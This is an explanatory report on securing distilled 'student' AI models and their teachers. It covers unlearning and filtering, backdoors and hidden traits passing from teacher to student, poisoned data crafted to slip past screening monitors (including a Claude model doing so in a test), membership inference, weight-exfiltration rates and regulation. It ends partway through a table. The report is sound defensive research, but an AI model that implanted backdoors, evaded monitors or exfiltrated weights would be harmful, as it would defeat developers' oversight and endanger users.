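Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The model gained 57 points over K3 without the removal and 48 points with it. The remaining 48 points presumably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

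A filter on a transfer set would probably have the same problem. A filter for attacks would have let through the defensive reasoning traces that improved a student's hacking in OpenAI's experiment. Biology may be easier to filter than hacking, because it depends more on particular facts and less on general programming skill, and DeepSeek's smaller models lost facts much faster than they lost reasoning. But Moonshot's test covered only software, so it doesn't show whether biology is easier to filter.

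Safety training doesn't remove the knowledge either. A safety teacher like the one Reflection used for Beam teaches a student when to refuse, but doesn't make it unable to help. Reflection also filtered Beam's original training data, mainly for duplicates, personal information and sexual or otherwise harmful content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

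### How long a removal lasts

A thief who has the student's weights can fine-tune the missing skill back in. The useful question is how much training that takes.

*DETER* (2026) measures how many tokens of fine-tuning a model needs to learn a subject its developer tried to keep out of it, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The researchers train one model on data with the most medical fifth removed, then fine-tune it on medical papers and count the tokens it needs to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. They score other methods relative to that number, including unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to lose a skill. Of the unlearning methods tried, RMU took the most fine-tuning to undo. It scrambles the model's internal activations when the text is about the unwanted subject.

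Even perfect filtering doesn't guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that if training uses none of a harmful data set, the weights contain no information about that set. The proof doesn't cover how quickly the model would learn the material later. To show that this speed doesn't depend only on the information in the weights, the researchers rescaled two sets of numbers in a model's attention layers. Attention depends on the product of the two sets, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every output the same but changes the size of the steps that training takes. This kind of rescaling reversed which of two models relearned faster, without removing any more data or changing what either model did.

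A developer therefore has to attack its own student to find out how hard a removed capability is to restore. A thief may also try harder than the developer did, with more data, more computing power or better training settings.

### Distilling from a teacher that has unlearned

Unlearning on its own is weak, because it mostly hides a skill that is still in the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation can make it last. Their method has three steps:

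1. Train the teacher to perform badly on the unwanted subject and normally on everything else.
2. Create a new student with random weights.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary, unlabelled text.

The student learns by copying the teacher's outputs. If the teacher has a hidden skill that no longer affects those outputs, the student has little to learn it from.

Lee and colleagues first tested the idea with a perfect teacher. They trained a 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a student with random weights to match the English-only model's probabilities until each behaved almost identically to it. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the worst result for each.

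The bilingual model quickly relearned Korean, even though its outputs had matched those of a model trained only on English. The student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same result. Testing a student's outputs is therefore not enough to show that a skill is gone, because the student's starting weights also affect how quickly it can relearn the skill.

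The researchers then replaced the perfect teacher with teachers unlearned by three ordinary methods. Distillation made the removal last longer with all three, and in some cases the student relearned almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. However, the student's resistance to relearning depended on how well the teacher had been unlearned. In arithmetic, the method that pushed the teacher towards random guesses left it with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the unwanted operations. RMU left its teacher with 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted operations, and the student distilled from that teacher resisted relearning less well.

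Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

α controls how much of the teacher the student keeps, and β is the strength of the noise. A larger α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

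The results were weaker on a more realistic test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which asks multiple-choice questions related to biological and cyber weapons. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-weight model from Google, and tried seven ways of restoring the removed knowledge. Distillation slowed relearning in every setting, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers blame too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as Google's original training. They did not test whether a student could carry out an attack, and every student was the same size as its teacher.

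Many published pipelines would not get the full benefit because their students don't start from random weights. Xiaomi's student starts from the same checkpoint as its teachers, and DeepSeek built R1's students from finished open models. If the starting model already has the unwanted skill, distillation may only hide it, as it hid the bilingual model's Korean. A student pruned from the teacher is an even worse starting point because it contains some of the teacher's weights. The method suits distillation from the first token of training, a practice that Busbridge and colleagues report for Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

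The unlearned teacher is also another file to protect. It looks harmless in ordinary tests, but it is a full-sized model that still holds the hidden skill, which a thief could restore with a few steps of fine-tuning.

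## Can a compromised teacher or transfer set corrupt the student?

An attacker can sabotage the student through either the teacher or the transfer set. The attacker can secretly fine-tune the teacher or swap its weights file, and let the student copy the new behaviour. Slipping altered records into the transfer set may take much less access. If some of the prompts come from the web or from customers, an outsider could plant one without breaking in.

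The hardest change to notice is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test because they don't contain the trigger.

### The wrong teacher behind a working interface

A scoring interface like Xiaomi's hides the teacher's weights, so the student's trainer can't check them. Any model with the same vocabulary can return log-probabilities in the right format, including an out-of-date, tampered or broken teacher.

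A teacher can be corrupted by accident. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in distilled models, describes a saved Gemma teacher whose weights had different names from the ones the loading software expected. The software filled in the missing weights with random numbers and gave no error. The researchers discarded the run, made the loader reject missing or unexpected weights, and tested each teacher's behaviour before using it again. Checking the file alone would not have revealed the fault, because it arose during loading.

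### Which backdoors pass from teacher to student

The main experiment in that study tested where a student's backdoor comes from. Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned teachers with 3 to 4 billion weights to give a fixed refusal whenever a request contained a rare two-letter string. During fine-tuning, the string appeared at random places in the request for some teachers and only at the end for others. Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and a smaller student from the same family trained on the teacher's answers and probabilities.

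The researchers tested every model on 120 new requests, with the trigger, with six other rare strings, and with nothing added. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. In the table, the gap is the refusal rate on the trigger minus the average rate on the other strings, in percentage points.

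| Student and trigger position | Teacher refuses: trigger / other strings | Student refuses: trigger / other strings | Student's gap | Gap without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | −3 | −1 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights, end | 99.5% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 51 | 1 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, random | 99.5% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 19 | 3 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 91 | 89 |
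| Gemma, 1 billion weights, random | 99.9% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 54 | 10 |
| Gemma, 1 billion weights, end | 99.7% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 81 | 77 |

When the trigger came at the end of the request, all three student families learned the backdoor. The Llama and Gemma students learned it almost as well from the 150 poisoned records without a teacher, so a developer that had vetted only the teacher would have missed the problem.

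The small Qwen student's backdoor depended on the teacher mostly through its text. When the student trained on the teacher's answers without the probabilities, it refused 62% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 95% for full distillation and about 10% with no teacher. An interface that returns only text would therefore have weakened this backdoor without stopping it. The triggered records were identical in the text-only and no-teacher sets, so the difference between those two refusal rates came from the 2,850 clean answers. The researchers suggest that text from a related model is easier for a student to fit than human writing, which may leave the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples.

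A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. The Llama teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 71% of requests with the wrong string, which a tester might well have noticed by chance. Their students refused 6%. Gemma teachers trained the same way responded to a trigger in the middle of a request 44% to 89% of the time, while their students did so at most 14% of the time. A tester who put the trigger only in the middle would have judged those students much safer than they were.

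The backdoor disappeared in every family when none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, even though the teacher still had it. This result is encouraging for a developer that controls its prompts, but it applies only to simple triggers. Other researchers have designed triggers that carry over to the student even when the transfer set never contains the full trigger.

Very few bad prompts may be enough to implant a backdoor. In the Qwen family, 60 triggered prompts had almost no effect and 150 produced the full backdoor. The experiment doesn't show whether this depends on the number of bad prompts or their share of the data, but Sumit and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the number matters more. If so, 150 bad records could be just as harmful in the 10-billion-token run, where they would make up 0.045% of the 333,000 answers. However, the experiment used small models and a harmless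 target behaviour, refusal. Chat models already refuse readily, so a refusal may be easier to implant than a more complicated action.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Someone could have searched that transfer set for the trigger. Other traits leave nothing obvious to search for. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. They called this subliminal learning. It worked only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the same starting weights.

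*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings about how this happens. Telling a teacher to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the data. The transfer also depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly prevents the transfer, but a developer can't find them without some idea of which traits to compare.

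In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complex than a liking for owls could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The traits were skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat. They removed anything related to each trait from the training data and used the same base model for the teacher and the student.

| What the teacher did | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
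|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the outputs of a small random network (variance explained) | Unrelated text, top-32 probabilities | 92% | 38% | 27% for a simple linear fit |
| Counted letters correctly | Unrelated answers, text only | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number lists, top-32 probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with male names |
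| Cheated at chess | Number lists, top-32 probabilities | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

Students learned these traits better from probabilities than from text. A student trained only on sampled text learned the right answer format for the random network but none of the mapping. The French backdoor did transfer through text alone with a different teacher, but this required 50 times as many number lists and reached only 17.0% at its peak. Training on more detailed outputs can therefore help transfer a hidden trait along with the skills the developer wants.

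Tests in the same study confirmed that the base model matters. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen letter-counting teacher's answers, no better than before, though it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly. This is reassuring for the most common kind of internal distillation, because a small student can't start from the weights of a much larger teacher unless the developer prunes it from that teacher. Xiaomi's students are more exposed, because they and their specialist teachers start from the same checkpoint.

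Different starting weights don't guarantee safety, however. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that hidden preferences could cross between model families and survive all 11 of the data-level defences they tried. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes such transfer to prompts that cover a broad range of subjects. Ordinary transfer sets also cover a broad range. The paper still describes subliminal learning as most consistent when teacher and student share a base model.

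A trait can also reach the student without any text from the teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's preference reached a student through the scores the judge gave to the student's own answers. The researchers didn't detect any transfer when they built the judge on another model. On-policy distillation usually returns a number for every token, which is much more information than a judge's single score per answer, so developers shouldn't assume that a teacher can't pass on a trait if it returns only scores. But the study used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much would pass in distillation.

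None of this evidence shows how often hidden traits spread in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that hidden traits can transfer. They deliberately chose artificial tasks and got stronger transfer by fine-tuning only the attention layers, which isn't standard practice.

### Poison that passes screening

Developers screen training data for harmful content before they use it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor that closely resembled Anthropic's production monitors. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

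The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outsider who plants a few web pages usually can't test them against a developer's private filter first, but an insider who can submit data and see what the filter rejects might be able to. Developers therefore have reason to restrict and log access to the filter.

Screening also tends to check each record or batch separately, but a batch that is harmless alone can become harmful when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists written by a teacher instructed to answer in German. Every prompt came from a user called Michael. The student never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

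They found the same pattern in other kinds of data, including some that didn't come from a teacher.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from the German teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Takes on a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading test | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
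| Mislabelled images of digits, for a small image classifier | Misreads other digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. A toy version shows what happens next. Let the task have strength 2 and the trigger strength 1, with weights *a* and *b*. To fit the poisoned examples, the model needs

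2*a* + *b* = 1

Ridge regression prefers small weights, so it chooses the solution with the smallest *a*² + *b*², which is *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. The task then accounts for 0.8 of the behaviour and the trigger for 0.2. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so mentioning Michael in one produces only 0.2 of the behaviour. Clean lists contain the task without German, which adds a second condition, 2*a* = 0. This makes *b* = 1, so the trigger produces the full behaviour on any question.

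Running just as many steps on the poison alone produced no German, so more training doesn't explain the result. Twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4.0% German. The clean data has to resemble the poison, and unrelated instructions didn't cause the effect by themselves. But a developer that pools several teams' answers to similar prompts could easily create such a mixture accidentally. Training a test model on each team's batch separately would then miss a backdoor that appears when the batches are combined.

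### What the student reveals about its training records

Sensitive records can also leak from the transfer set to whoever uses the student. In some forms of on-policy distillation, the developer gives the teacher a reference answer, such as a doctor's confidential notes, but withholds it from the student. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who already has a record can tell if the developer used it, an attack called membership inference.

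The researchers' attack has the student write new answers to the record's prompt, then compares the probability the student gives each token with the probabilities from similar models trained without that record. If the student gives a token a higher probability than every comparison model does, that is evidence that the record was in the training set. They tested the attack on 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, with 512 records used in training and 512 unused records for each.

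The measure of success was the chance that the attack scored a randomly chosen used record higher than an unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack averaged 0.875, while the best earlier method for each student averaged 0.614. When the student returned only text, the attack still averaged 0.75, so hiding the student's probabilities reduces the leak but doesn't stop it.

The attacker must have the prompt and its reference answer, the student's starting model, the training settings, similar data and the teacher. An outsider would lack access to a closed flagship teacher, but an insider might be allowed to query it. False matches are also a problem when few of the candidate records were used. Against the most exposed medical student, the attack found 74% of used records and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If only 100 of 100,000 candidate records had been used, it would find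 74 of them along with 999 false matches.

Protecting the records reduces how much the student gains from training. On the medical task, normal training raised the smallest Qwen student's test score by 3.98 points, and the attack scored 0.97 against it. Training only a small set of added weights reduced the gain to 2.46 points and the attack's score to 0.79. Also limiting each record's influence and adding noise lowered the attack's score to 0.50, but left a gain of only 0.04 points. The trade-off was better in mathematics, where the most protected student kept 1.67 of the 5.00 points gained with normal training.

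### Which checks help, and how far

Signing approved versions of the teacher prevents simple substitution. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit. When the developer approves a teacher, it can sign a hash of the weights and have the scoring service refuse to load any file that doesn't match. This check won't reveal a backdoor trained into the teacher before approval, and it wouldn't have caught the loading fault in the Gemma experiment.

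To detect a swapped or altered teacher, the developer has to test the running service. It could record the approved teacher's log-probabilities on a fixed set of texts, then send the same texts to the service at intervals and compare the results. A teacher with random weights would fail immediately. A secretly fine-tuned teacher would probably give slightly different log-probabilities, though the developer has to allow for small differences between machines. An attacker who controls the server could recognise the test texts and pass them to the genuine model, so the texts need to look like ordinary requests from the trainer.

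The transfer set needs its own records. For each example, the developer can keep a hash, the version of the teacher that wrote it, the source of the prompt and the filters it passed. The developer can then use the hash to detect any later change, and the source to remove everything from a supplier that turns out to be malicious and identify the students trained on it. These records are small enough to keep after the developer deletes the set to limit theft. But a correct record doesn't establish that a prompt was harmless. Removing the triggered prompts eliminated the backdoor in all the families Sumit and colleagues tested, so checking where prompts come from may be more effective than inspecting the answers.

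Comparing several independent data sets for the same task can also help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that combines the predictions of students trained on different sets, so that a trait present in only a minority of the sets doesn't show in the combined output. The students trained on contaminated sets still learn the trait.

Starting the student from a different base model prevents much of subliminal learning, but not backdoors that the training examples openly demonstrate. Using a different base model may also make distillation less effective: Ma and colleagues' student gained almost nothing in mathematics from a stronger teacher that didn't share its starting checkpoint. A developer that wants to keep a shared starting point could train a second, cheaper student from another base model on the same data. If only the original student shows a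 suspicious trait, subliminal learning is a likely cause.

The developer still has to test the finished student, because a clean result for the teacher doesn't show that the student is clean. Sumit and colleagues recommend giving the teacher and student the same inputs, trying triggers in several positions, and training another student on the same prompts without the teacher to see what a student learns from the data alone. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest using the complete mixture for that comparison.

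The tests also have to look for traits other than those the developer knows the teacher has. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with a favourite colour sometimes shifted the student more towards a similar colour than towards their own. A tester can also try only a small fraction of possible triggers. Draganov and colleagues' audits of finished models sometimes detected that an attack had taken place, but did worse when the behaviour was behind a backdoor.

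## Does a student need the same protection as its teacher?

After testing a student model, its developer has to decide where to keep the weights and who may copy them. It can base the student's protection on what the student can do. It can automatically give the student the same protection as its teacher, in case the tests missed something the student inherited. Or it can protect the student less, since many people will use it and freely downloadable models will soon match it.

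### Judging the student by what it can do

The harm from a theft depends on what the thief can do with the model. If a stolen student can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer, the thief gains a cheap model and the developer loses some revenue. The strictest protection is expensive and restricts where a model can run. A developer that applied it to every student would lose most of the benefit of distilling, which is a model it can run cheaply in many places.

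The difficulty is measuring what the student can do. A test shows only the abilities that the testers brought out, and a thief can keep trying for years. More post-training nearly tripled Kimi K3's hacking score, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual model quickly relearned its hidden Korean. A developer who discovers after a theft that the student could do more than its tests suggested can't add protection to the stolen copy.

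Developers can reduce this risk by testing a version they deliberately made as dangerous as they can. They still have to guess how much effort a thief would put in.

### Judging the student by its descent

A developer knows which teacher it used, even when it is unsure what the student can do. A rule that bases a student's protection on its teacher works even when a test misses a capability, and the developer can't set a threshold in its own favour. The case for such a rule is strongest where evidence is scarce, such as on how much skill in hacking or biology a student inherits.

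Whether a model was distilled from another is a poor guide to its capability. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight R1 student came close to its teacher in maths, while the 1.5-billion-weight one fell far behind. A rule that gave every student its teacher's protection would protect both equally. It would also ignore an equally capable model that had no teacher, although a thief wouldn't care how the developer had trained it. And it is hard to decide which models count as students, since a student can teach another student, and ordinary web text now includes a lot of writing by AI models.

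A student's descent from a frontier model is a better reason to test it than to skip testing. Until the results are in, descent is also a sensible default basis for deciding how to protect the student, because its weights are already worth stealing. If the student was pruned from its teacher, the developer should guard it like the teacher until it knows how much the remaining weights would help a thief.

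### Protecting the student less

Keeping a model secret is mostly useful until anyone can download a better one, because a thief then has little reason to steal it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, both did well on Moonshot's hacking test. A student that is worse at hacking than these models gives a criminal little new help. The developer could take the money it would have spent on protecting that student and use it to protect the teacher instead.

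However, a student could be worse than the best open model at hacking but better at biology, so the developer has to compare the student with open models on each dangerous skill separately. Even a lead of a few months over open models can be valuable if software companies use that time to fix flaws that the student could help attackers exploit.

If millions of people use the student, sabotage such as a backdoor could do a lot of harm even if better models are free to download. The argument for less protection therefore applies only to the secrecy of the weights, not their integrity.

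### What the developers' frameworks require

The draft SL5 standard sets protection according to a model's capability. The developer designates which models are covered, and Thiergart and colleagues allow lower-risk models to run outside the weight enclaves. The draft also suggests that a covered model could write plans for experiments and send them out to less capable models to run. A student could be one of those less capable models, even if its teacher is a covered model.

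The draft mainly addresses the situation of a company close to automating AI research. A student that is good at research could therefore need an enclave even if it knows little about weapons.

Under the draft, a student designated as covered must stay inside the isolated network, where customers can't send it requests. A developer that made the student to serve customers would lose its product, so it has a strong reason to set the threshold high or test the student leniently.

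OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie protection to capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares several companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models if their capability rises unexpectedly. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each of its thresholds, such as SL2 for a model that gives serious help with biological weapons and SL4 for one that could automate AI research.

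Anthropic began with a similar system. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a capability level, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

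The newer policy relies less on fixed levels. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports. Its notes on the old levels are in an appendix. How Anthropic protects a student may therefore depend more on the argument in a risk report than on an automatically assigned level.

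Developers sometimes, but not always, place a small model in a lower tier than their larger ones. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its ASL-2 standard, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic said it chose the lower standard because tests of Haiku itself showed only limited risk of helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, the same High ratings as the flagship.

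### How the EU treats a student

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

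Counting the teacher's computation can put a student over the threshold. Training a 30-billion-weight student on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. But under a recital to the Act, the computation used to generate synthetic data also counts. If the trillion-weight teacher used all its weights for each of those 10 trillion tokens, it would add 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the student would exceed the threshold. A teacher that used only 49 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, would add about 10²⁴ operations, and the student would stay below the threshold.

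In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting warn that this threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, although they wrote the chapter for the 5 to 15 companies at the frontier. They suggest that the Commission consider thresholds based on capability, which would suit student models better than counting operations.

If the student does count, its developer must protect it against a stated set of attackers, however small the model is. These attackers include insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The outside group closely matches RAND's description of a criminal group at SL3.

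The chapter allows less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. For a student, the obvious comparison is its teacher. To qualify, the student must score no higher than the teacher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, must not create a materially different kind of risk, and must have no other known difference likely to make it materially more dangerous. The developer must already have judged the teacher's risks acceptable and reported on them to the EU's AI Office, unless the teacher was on the market before the code came out.

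A student that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators. But if the teacher later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference or fully assess the student.

Being safer than its teacher doesn't reduce the security a student needs. The European Commission makes an exception only if the student's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exception turns the argument for protecting students less into a rule. Under the code's glossary, the developer has to compare individual versions of the two models, so it can't rely on a model family's general reputation.

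The exemption has two weaknesses. It leaves unclear whether a student counts as "inferior" if it is worse than the open model at most things but better at one. Under the chapter, readers should settle doubtful points in light of its purpose, reducing systemic risk, so a cautious developer would compare the models skill by skill. The exemption also covers the entire security commitment, including measures against sabotage such as checking training data for tampering. A developer that uses the exemption should still keep those measures.

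### How New York and California treat a student

According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), New York's RAISE Act as first signed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

Even this rule depended partly on capability, because the law defined distillation as a way to train "a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities". The cost limit could also have excluded a fairly large project. Training the 30-billion-weight student on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.25 million accelerator-hours, or $2.5 million at $2 an hour. Running the trillion-weight teacher would bring the total to about $30 million, so whether the rule covered the student would have depended on whether that cost counted.

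The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no distillation rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators removed the rule when they brought the definition of a frontier model closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

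The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the operations used in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It has no provision for data that another model generated. The 30-billion-weight student would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in its own training.

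New York's RAISE Act no longer covers most small distilled models, but a large student can still qualify through its own training. Training a 500-billion-weight student on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is enough to qualify. A student pruned from a frontier teacher might also qualify at any size, because pruning arguably modifies an existing model, in which case the teacher's training would count too. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* is therefore too broad in concluding that the law no longer covers distilled models.

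The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats students in much the same way. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and modifications. A small student trained from random weights would normally fall below the threshold, even if its teacher was covered.

California's and New York's laws both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes California's requirement. New York's law defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model. A company could therefore describe how it protects the teacher and leave out a small student that isn't a frontier model but is just as good at hacking. The framework must also address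 the risks of using frontier models internally, so it still covers the teacher during distillation.

New York also treats open models differently from the EU. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim the exclusion by pointing to an open model that gives the same dangerous instructions.

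### Why the same cap gives a student less protection

Suppose a developer caps the data leaving its enclave at about 32 kB per second, so that a 1 TB teacher would take a year to steal. A student with 30 billion weights at one byte each is a 30 GB file, which would take about 11 days to steal at that rate.

The table also shows the effect of Brown and colleagues' compression to 1.15 bits per weight. The thief's chance of success comes from their formula, assuming a 1% daily risk of detection.

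| File | Size | Time to leave at 32 kB per second | Thief's chance of finishing unnoticed | Cap that would make it take a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 TB | 1 year | 3% | 32 kB per second |
| Teacher, compressed | 144 GB | 53 days | 59% | 4.6 kB per second |
| Student | 30 GB | 11 days | 90% | 950 bytes per second |
| Student, compressed | 4.3 GB | 38 hours | 98% | 137 bytes per second |

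To protect the uncompressed student as strongly as the uncompressed teacher, the cap would have to be 33 times lower, at 950 bytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 240 tokens per second, enough for only a few people reading answers as the student generates them.

Most students have to produce far more text than that. If a million customers each received 1,000 tokens a day, the service would send out 4 GB a day, which would add up to the size of the student in about a week. A cap on output loose enough for normal use therefore could not prevent a slow theft. A developer would have to rely more on keeping attackers away from the weights, and on the other measures Thiergart and colleagues recommend, such as analysing traffic patterns and looking for data hidden in ordinary outputs.

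### More copies, in more places

A small file is also easier to steal from a single machine. An 80 GB accelerator can hold the entire 30 GB student, while the 1 TB teacher needs at least 13 such accelerators. An intruder who takes over one server may therefore get a complete student. A popular student may run on thousands of servers in many countries, each with its own staff and suppliers.

The EU chapter requires developers to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and to receive an alert if someone copies them to a device outside the company's control. Developers must also encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only in temporary memory. These tasks are manageable for a teacher in one data centre, but much harder for a student that the company copies to new servers whenever demand rises. They are harder still during on-policy distillation, when the trainer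 may send out a new version of the student after every step.

Some customers want to run a model on their own hardware. The developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a chip that proves it is running approved software. This approach, called confidential computing, is meant to hide the weights even from the machine's owner. But the owner can open the machine, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks. They also warn that the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends partly on the computer's main processor.

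A student is harder to protect on phones, because the developer can't inspect the phones, guard them or reliably get them back. A developer should assume that someone will eventually extract the weights of any student it puts on millions of phones. Shipping such a student is close to publishing its weights, so the developer should test it as it would before publishing them.

### Deciding how to protect a student

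Capability should decide the student's tier, with descent setting the default until the tests are finished. The developer can work through the decision in this order:

1. Keep the student and its checkpoints under the teacher's protection.
2. Make the most dangerous version of the student that a thief could plausibly make.
3. Compare that version with the developer's capability thresholds.
4. Give the best downloadable model the same treatment and the same tests.
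5. Set the student's tier, where it may run and who may export it.
6. Test again when the student, its tools or the best open model changes.

For the second step, the testers should remove the student's refusals, fine-tune it on any dangerous skill that seems weak or missing, and give it useful tools and a large reasoning budget. The European Commission already asks for much of this. Its chapter requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 working days for most kinds of test.

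The computing needn't cost much. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens takes about 125 accelerator-hours, or $250 at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning on realistic hacking tasks would cost more, and so would hiring the experts needed to design the tests and judge the results.

Developers should include a safety margin when they compare scores with the thresholds, as the EU chapter requires, because even good testers miss things. But a margin can't replace the fine-tuning, because further training can raise a score by far more than any margin a developer is likely to choose, as it did with K3.

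The testers need to strengthen the open model as well as the student, because a thief could fine-tune either one. Strengthening only the student would exaggerate what a theft adds, and strengthening only the open model would understate it.

OpenAI followed much of this procedure before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. It compared the strengthened versions with its own closed models and with other open ones. The strengthened versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold in both biology and hacking. They may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI judged that they didn't substantially advance what was already available. The results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

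| Result for the strengthened student | Secrecy | Where it may run | Export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below every threshold | Ordinary commercial protection | The developer's servers, customers' servers or phones | The final version only |
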